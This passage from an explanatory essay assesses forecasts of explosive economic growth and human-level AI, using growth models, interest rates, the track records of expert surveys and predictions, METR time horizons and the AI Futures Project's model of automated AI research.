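Roodman considered AI the most plausible cause of another acceleration. It could restore the link between output and the number of workers, which broke when birth rates fell, because an economy could turn its output into more AI workers, much as farming societies turned food into more people. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, argued in a later report that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out such an acceleration. The report also discusses strong objections, including that growth of 30% a year is far above anything yet observed and that some work may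 be hard to automate. The timing depends on when machines can replace human workers, which records of past harvests and populations don't show.

### Nordhaus's early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence that explosive growth was approaching. He asked how easily computers and other capital can replace labor. If they can replace it easily, growth can accelerate as computing gets cheaper, but if they can replace it only partly, the remaining human work holds back the whole economy.

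Easy replacement should show up in economic statistics well before growth explodes, and Nordhaus tested for seven signs of it. For example, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, and owners of capital should receive a rising share of national income. Computers and software should make up a growing share of all capital. Consumers should also spend a growing share of their money on information products, because otherwise cheap computing will affect only a shrinking part of the economy.

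Only two of the seven signs were present in the US data. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was information technology's share of capital. Nordhaus extended both trends and found that they would take on the order of a century to reach the levels he associated with a singularity.

More recent figures strengthen one of these signs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that workers' share of business income fell from about 63% in 2000 to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. At the average rate of decline since 2000, the share would take more than 140 years to reach zero. Labor productivity grew by roughly 2–3% a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in the 2010s but no faster than during the internet boom around 2000. Nordhaus's test for productivity requires growth that keeps accelerating, and two years of faster growth are too few to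 show that.

His method is better at showing whether an acceleration has started than at dating one. If AI systems became able to do most jobs within a few years, the shares of income and capital could change much faster than their past trends, and the statistics might give only a short warning.

### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets might give an earlier warning because prices reflect what investors expect. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in a January 2023 essay and developed it in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be either far richer or dead in twenty years, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings.

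The standard equation for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, makes the argument precise:

r = ρ + m + θg

Here ρ measures impatience, m is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, g is 2% and m is zero, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone instead expected growth of 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

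Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation to compare countries, and found that higher expected growth was associated with higher long-term real interest rates. But in January 2023 the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of only about 1.5%. They concluded that markets did not expect AI to cause either explosive growth or extinction within those 30 years.

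The signal is much weaker if investors are unsure. Suppose growth might jump from 2% to 30% after twenty years. With the same values for impatience and θ, the equation implies these rates on a 30-year bond:

| Chance of explosive growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

Investors value the bond mainly for the futures in which they will still need the money, so even a 50% chance of explosive growth adds only about two percentage points to its interest rate. A similar chance of extinction has nearly the same effect. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors were not confident of an early singularity, but they give little reason to think investors had ruled one out.

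Real rates on 30-year US bonds rose to about 2.5% in 2025. In this model, AI alone could explain a one-point rise only if investors saw at least a 26% chance of explosive growth or extinction within those 30 years. Heavy government borrowing and tighter monetary policy are more ordinary explanations.

Markets may also be wrong. An investor who foresees a singularity can profit by betting on higher interest rates, but only if other investors come to agree before it happens, because profits would be worthless after extinction and might matter little in a world of abundance. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer that believers could still gain by borrowing and spending more now. But few people can borrow large sums for decades without collateral, so the believers who can do this may be too few to move the price of government debt.

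The equation also treats everyone as one average person. A worker who expects AI to make the country rich but take away their own wages has reason to save more, which would lower interest rates. Caleb Maresca found the opposite effect in a 2025 model in which households that own more capital when advanced AI arrives also control more AI labor. Households would then accept lower returns on capital to secure that position, but would lend only at high interest, pushing one-year rates to 10–16%. The expected distribution of the gains can therefore affect interest rates as much as their expected date.

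In a 2025 study, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond markets around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, this means investors had lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. But a more capable AI model seems unlikely to make investors expect less growth, unless they had hoped for a better one. The result may therefore reflect the limits of the theory as much as investors' views of AI.

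### When a fitted curve supports a forecast

A curve fitted to past growth supports a forecast only while the process that produced that growth continues. In 1994, more than thirty years before the date it predicted, von Foerster's formula still gave almost exactly the right population, but it implied growth of 3% a year when the actual rate was about 1.5% and falling. Larger populations no longer grew faster, and checking only the total would not have revealed this.

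New data should also leave the date roughly unchanged, but the date for population has moved later. Data up to 1958 gave 2026, data up to 1998 gave dates between the 2050s and the 2070s, and data up to 2019 gave 2175. The methods differ, but the delay is far larger than the stated margins of error. Roodman's date for economic output also moved later, by almost a year for every year of new data.

The long record of output is still evidence that growth rates can change greatly, which is a reason not to be certain that the economy will keep growing at 2% or 3% a year. But dating the next acceleration requires evidence about its cause, which means evidence about AI if AI is the cause.

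## How accurate have predictions and expert surveys been?

Researchers and writers have offered dates since the 1950s, and the best-known early dates were much too soon. More recent surveys of AI researchers gave later dates, but one of their forecasts, for when AI would solve famous mathematical problems, was more than twenty years too late.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of them gave a time for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint for ranges and, for predictions that gave probabilities, the year by which the chance reached 50%. He had to use his judgment on phrases like "during this century",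 which could mean a range or a deadline.

The predicted years were often fifty years apart, but many fell a similar number of years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A common explanation is that a date twenty years away makes the work sound important, but nobody can prove it wrong during the forecaster's career.

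Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet. The column they had taken for a list of experts actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' fields:

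| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small but differ greatly. The cluster comes mainly from futurists and AGI researchers, and people are more likely to choose to work on AGI if they already expect it to succeed.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 predictions, excluding duplicates and other unsuitable entries. The median predicted date since 2000 is 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered predictions publicly gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Someone who expects nothing for a century has little reason to announce it, so published predictions will make the field look more optimistic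 than it is.

AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 had similar waiting times between the prediction and the predicted date. If forecasters had been converging on a fixed date, those waits should have shrunk by about a year every year. The similarity is only weak evidence that the predicted date keeps receding, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

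Armstrong and Sotala had good reason to expect poor forecasts. Psychologists find that experts judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Human-level AI will arrive once at most, and a forecaster may wait decades for feedback. Work that only takes effort is also easier to predict than work that needs a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could schedule. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026.

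### Do people predict AI just within their own lifetime?

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes Kelly's suggestion that people predict exciting technologies will arrive in the last years in which they could still live to see them. It is natural to suspect this of singularity predictions, because a singularity might abolish aging. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity.

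The data do not support the idea that forecasters tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the forecaster's remaining lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, in either direction. If the idea were right, waiting times would fall steeply with age: a 30-year-old would typically predict a wait of about fifty years, and a 70-year-old a wait of ten or fifteen. AI Impacts found practically no correlation between age and predicted waiting time (−0.017).

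### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book made many predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 for 2009 and graded them himself. He marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", which together make 86%, another 17 as partially correct and only 3 as wrong. Other people have given him much lower marks:

| Judges | Material | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
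|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | 171 statements for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The two middle rows come from Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). The nine volunteers could not decide about the remaining 12%. Armstrong later recruited new judges through *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020). Slashdot reported that these judges rated 52% of the statements plainly false and 12% plainly true.

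Leeway on timing explains little of the gap. Kurzweil counted a prediction as essentially correct if he expected it to come true within a year or two. For example, he had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second for 2009, and IBM planned to start running one in 2012. Without these near misses he would still score 78%. Armstrong's volunteers also allowed for delays, accepting anything that had happened by 2011.

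Vague wording matters more. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and in jewelry such as rings and earrings. He marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped music players to their clothes. In scoring his prediction that people would typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, he counted the printer on the desk and noted that a single chip might hold several processors. *Assessing Kurzweil* was stricter, requiring the volunteers to judge each statement as a reader in 1999 would have understood it and to give no credit for ambiguity.

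A score also depends on how the judges divide up the text. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, but thought local roads would remain conventional. If a judge treats this as two predictions, he was half right, though only the one about intelligent roads was risky. Luu, a programmer who grades long-range forecasts, was even stricter in *Futurist predictions*, checking a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions and giving him 7%, compared with 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the business futurist Patrick Dixon. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found his record hard to score.

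Forty-two percent is a respectable result for specific claims about technology ten years ahead. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, considered Kurzweil a surprisingly good forecaster but a very inaccurate judge of his own record. However, his predictions are not independent. Many of them apply the expectation of cheaper computing to different products, so a long list of correct predictions partly counts the same success repeatedly.

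Kurzweil's success rate fell from 42% for predictions ten years ahead to 24% for those twenty years ahead. In most of his errors, the technology arrived later than he expected or not at all. The judges of his predictions for 2019 unanimously rejected five statements outright, which all concerned virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. One reader of the first assessment noticed that he tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did better on software. He predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

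This pattern favors his 2029 date for human-level AI over his 2045 singularity, which requires robots in the brain. Luu points out that in 2001 Kurzweil expected that within a decade medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this to happen by 2029, so the date had slipped 18 years in 15 years. None of the scored predictions tests his most important claim, that progress will stay exponential once machines surpass people.

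### From Michie's poll to Müller and Bostrom

Surveys avoid relying on people who volunteer their opinions, but their results depend on who answers. The British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them expected human-level intelligence to take at least fifty years. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of the famous optimists of their time.

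*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the survey that Bostrom used in his 2014 book. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which such a machine would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied.

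| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that the median for the whole sample is 2040 largely because so many AGI enthusiasts replied. Only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, and their median was 2050. Answers also varied widely. The average year for a 50% chance was 2081, with a standard deviation of 153 years, because some respondents gave very distant dates. Another 4% thought the chance would never reach 50%, and 16.5% thought it would never reach 90%.

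An earlier poll shows how much results depend on who is asked and what they are asked. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 participants answered a question about when machines could first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than fifty years, and another fifty said it would never happen.

### Every task or every occupation?

Katja Grace and her colleagues have run the largest surveys. They contact people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, which reduces the influence of AGI enthusiasts. Their 2016 survey had 352 respondents and their 2022 survey had 738. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted.

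Their definition of high-level machine intelligence is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's. Unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. A separate group of respondents considered the "full automation of labor", when machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
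|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The predicted date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, yet in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so this gap could arise without any respondent contradicting themselves.

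Grace and colleagues do not know why people gave later dates for full automation when asked about occupations. Those respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. Some may also have estimated when employers would actually replace all workers, despite the instruction to consider only what is feasible.

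A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of success within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that can do every task, the first method gave a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years away, and the second by 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two, so it depends partly on how Grace and colleagues averaged them.

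AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyzes the 2023 data and pools the questions about tasks and occupations. In this analysis, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even these figures leave out most of the disagreement among experts. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

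Dates also move between surveys in ways that are hard to explain. Grace and colleagues' date for every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then fell by 13 years in little more than a year. That fall has an obvious cause, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared between the two surveys. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when researchers went back in 2019 to people who had answered in 2016, the group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076. A shift of a decade or so in either direction is therefore not very informative unless something in the world explains it.

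### Forecasts that have come due

The surveys also covered narrower tasks, some of which were achieved earlier than forecast. In 2022 researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs by about 2027, but AI systems could do this within a year or two of the survey. In 2023 they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved three years after the survey.

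The AI experts' estimate for famous open problems in mathematics was more than two decades too late, even though mathematics was close to their own field. A single early success does not refute their forecast, which allowed for a wide range of years. Mathematics may also be unusually favorable to AI, since a computer can check proofs and reward correct ones. The same researchers expected to wait 17 years for a machine that could wire a new house, and the mathematical results do not show that this estimate is too long.

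### How soon after human level?

Respondents have changed their minds much less about how soon machines would far surpass humans after reaching human level. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of that point. The median answers were 10% and 75%. The most-cited authors gave lower medians of 5% and 50%, while the AGI group gave 15% and 90%.

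Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in all three of their surveys. The median answer for two years was 10% each time, and the median for thirty years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 and 2023. They also presented an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument had roughly an even chance of being broadly correct.

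Multiplying these answers gives a rough lower limit for the chance of superintelligence. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task by 2047, and a 60% chance that vastly better machines would follow within thirty years. If the two are independent, the chance of superintelligence by 2077 is at least 30%. Müller and Bostrom's figures give at least 37.5% by 2070. Both calculations treat the medians of a divided group as one person's opinion.

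Nobody has yet observed the period after human-level AI, so respondents have had little reason to revise their views of it. The stability of these answers is therefore not evidence that they are accurate.

### From fifty years to five

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can post probabilities and revise them at any time, and forecasters build up a public record. One long-running question is when the first general AI system will appear. To count, the system must pass a long Turing test with expert judges, assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems. Between 2020 and early 2025, the forecasters' estimate fell from about fifty years away to about five. By late 2025 it had moved slightly later, to around 2033.

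Forecasters may have responded sensibly to surprising evidence, or the early forecasts may have contained very little information. A simple calculation helps to weigh these explanations.

1. Suppose that in 2020 forecasters put even odds fifty years away and thought the event equally likely in each year it had not yet happened. This implies a 13% chance by 2030.
2. Five years later they put even odds at 2030, so the chance by that year had risen to 50%.
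3. If 13% was a sound estimate, about 13 out of 100 such events should happen. If the estimate rose to 50% in more than 26 of those cases, more than 13 of them would happen. A sound 13% should therefore rise to 50% at most about a quarter of the time.

A fall like the one on Metaculus should thus be uncommon and requires strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that the forecasters of 2020 were careless. By 2025, five years had passed without AGI, and under the original assumptions the chance of AGI in the next five was only about 7%. To raise this to 50%, the news from 2020 to 2025 had to be about 14 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it comes later. A factor that large is credible because the rapid progress of language models surprised many experts, though nobody can measure it directly.

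Repeated revisions in the same direction would be more worrying. If forecasters expect the next few AI models to shorten their estimate, they should shorten it now. The Metaculus date moved earlier over several years, which suggests that people reacted too slowly. It then moved later again, which suggests that they may also have overreacted at times.

On either explanation, the 2020 date alone was of little use for planning, because it hid the 13% chance of arrival by 2030.

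### Experts against proven forecasters

AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in prediction. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of 89 superforecasters with those of 80 experts on AI and other global risks. In 2025 it checked the forecasts that had come due.

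Across all of those questions, neither group was clearly more accurate. On AI, both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. For four AI tests, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters often start from how rarely things have changed in the past, which works well for elections and wars but can mislead them when a technology's progress is speeding up.

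The institute now runs a larger comparison, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It began in June 2025 and will follow computer scientists, industry professionals, policy researchers and economists for three years, alongside superforecasters and the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers in the first three rounds.

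In their explanations, panelists with high forecasts on whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one. Panelists with low forecasts mostly ignored such statements or dismissed them as corporate publicity.

The wording of questions remains a problem even with more careful respondents. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticizes how LEAP presents probabilities for broad scenarios of slow or rapid progress, because the answers may depend on how the scenarios are described. It cites an earlier survey by the same institute about the risk of human extinction. The median answer was 5% when people replied in percentages, and about 750,000 times lower when they replied in odds after seeing examples of other rare events.

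Forecasts are more accurate when the question is precise and the date is near. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checks a survey in which people predicted scores, about a year ahead, on five tests of skills relevant to AI research. The median forecast was mostly right. Most respondents were early in their AI careers and expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, sooner than the researchers in Grace's surveys did. Their success shows that informed people can extend a measured trend by a year. It is much weaker evidence for their 2040 date, which also depends on how high a machine must score before it can do people's jobs.

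## Can current AI progress be turned into a date?

Forecasters now have measurements of AI's abilities that Kurzweil and Bostrom lacked, and some use them to calculate when human-level AI will arrive. Two older rules give an answer based only on how long people have been trying to build it, which makes them a useful baseline for judging how much the measurements add.

### Estimates that use no trend

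In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a rule for estimating the chance of success after a run of failures. Suppose that every year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field, had the same unknown chance of producing human-level AI, and that any chance from 0 to 1 seemed equally plausible at the start. The average probability of n failures in a row is then 1/(n + 1). After 70 failures, the chance of 20 more is (1/91) ÷ (1/71), or 71/91, so the chance of human-level AI by 2046 is 1 − 71/91, about 22%. The same rule gives 1.4% for the next year and even odds by 2097.

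In 1993 the physicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that assumes we are observing a process at a random moment in its life. There is then a 95% chance that between 1/40 and 39/40 of its total duration has passed, so the time remaining is between 1/39 and 39 times the time elapsed. For a search that has lasted 70 years, this means success between 1.8 and 2,730 years from now, or between 2028 and about 4756. Gott's rule gives the same 22% chance of success in the next 20 years as Laplace's rule, and Laplace's rule has almost the same 95% range.

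Neither rule depends on what researchers have achieved, so both would give the same answer even if the programs of 2026 were no better than those of 1956. They also count every year equally, although far more people and computers now work on the problem. If research effort had doubled every ten years since 1956, the next decade would contain about as much effort as the previous seventy years. Counting effort instead of years would then raise the chance of success within 20 years from 22% to about 75%. Finally, the rules apply only if people agree that the event has not happened yet, and by 2026 they disagreed about whether human-level AI already existed.

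### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurement of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can grade.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks. For most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length.
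3. An AI model attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds where it crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so the horizon corresponds to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in that time.

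In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023. Models then became too good for the test, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

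In November 2026, METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. METR found faster progress than Cotra had predicted in January. She expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed 40, even though she knew the trend well and had raised her estimate in case it was speeding up.

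### What the horizon leaves out

Some of the uncertainty hardly affects the dates. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis to account for these estimates and for failed human attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at 3.6 months per doubling, this would shift a date by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

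The same proportional increase in the time horizon may also require different amounts of progress at different points. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This complicates the early part of the trend more than the recent part, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

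The choice of tasks matters much more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on easy-to-check programming tasks than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks for randomly chosen work inside AI companies.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a far larger gap, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. Naam compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. His central estimate for work at OpenAI is about 12 minutes, and his estimate for Google is about 9 minutes, so the extrapolated figure is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. When he compares the same models in both settings, the gap falls to 33 times for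 OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

Naam's comparison is indirect because he converts scores on a general capabilities index into METR's units. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, and he has no similar data from Anthropic. If the gap stayed at a factor of 133, it would delay any given horizon by seven doublings, or about two years. But he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts implied. If that is right, METR's doubling time is too short for ordinary work, and the delay gets longer every year.

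Models showed a similar weakness on METR's new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer cannot easily check such work, or the choice of a promising research direction.

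### From a working day to a working year

To get a date from the trend, a forecaster has to decide what horizon would count as human-level AI. One candidate is a working year of 2,000 hours. Going from a working day of 8 hours to 2,000 is a 250-fold increase, or about eight doublings. If the doubling time stays at d, this takes 8d. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, it takes

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … + 0.9⁷) = 5.7d

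The full series adds up to 10d, at which point the horizon is infinite. The next table also includes the case where each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. Its last two columns start from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, with a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | From 8 to 2,000 hours | 2,000-hour horizon | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 5.7d | March 2028 | November 2029 |
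| The same | 8d | July 2028 | never |
| 10% longer | 11.4d | January 2029 | never |

An infinite horizon would mean that a model succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length, which a tireless and reliable worker might do without infinite intelligence. But the date of November 2029 depends on the assumed 10%, which does not come from the data. With 5%, the date would be November 2032. The starting horizon does not affect the date, so a model with a horizon of eight minutes and the same doubling time would reach infinity on the same day.

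The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to less than four. That might be the start of a continuing acceleration or a single change to a faster exponential. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, and found no sign that growth was slowing toward a ceiling.

The dates for 2,000 hours differ by less than a year, so the shape of the curve matters much less. Treating them as dates for human-level AI assumes that success at year-long, automatically graded programming tasks would amount to human-level AI.

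### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to model the steps between better programming and superintelligence. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its first calculations relied heavily on METR's horizon. A new model followed in December 2025, with three stages:

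1. AI automates coding. This stage ends when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.
2. AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. This stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
3. Automated research improves AI until it surpasses top experts at virtually all intellectual work, and then goes further.

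The inputs include how fast computing power and human research staff grow, how much AI speeds up programmers, and how fast AI's research taste improves. In August 2026 the group stopped relying mainly on time horizons to date the first stage, partly because nobody knew which horizon would be long enough. It instead gave the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

A simplified version of that calculation uses three of Kokotajlo's central estimates: AI doubled programmers' speed, the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and full automation corresponded to 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore had to rise from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. In the full model, the doubling time also shortens as AI speeds up research.

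The five-month doubling time is partly Kokotajlo's judgment. In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported that their speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months. Kokotajlo used a longer one because the latest model was unusually far above the trend and because researchers he respected thought growth was slower. With a two-month doubling time, the simple calculation would give a date a year earlier, April or May 2027.

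The group changed its forecast sharply in November, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. At that time, he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, all the group's forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development.

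They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

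Most of these five forecasts use evidence from the same company in the same year, so they are not independent. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for only 44% of the speed-up, as Tadepalli's argument implies, its effect is closer to 1.4 times than 1.7. The February 2027 date moves later if the simulations must match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026.

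A model that gave an event less than a 4% chance three months before it happened is a weak basis for a precise new date. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. Their revision still has some support, because faster progress should bring the date forward even if nobody knows why progress sped up.

Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier, though not always as far. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration kept compounding, but called this a naive extrapolation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought many people were correcting too late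 for progress the companies had already described.

### Why Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree

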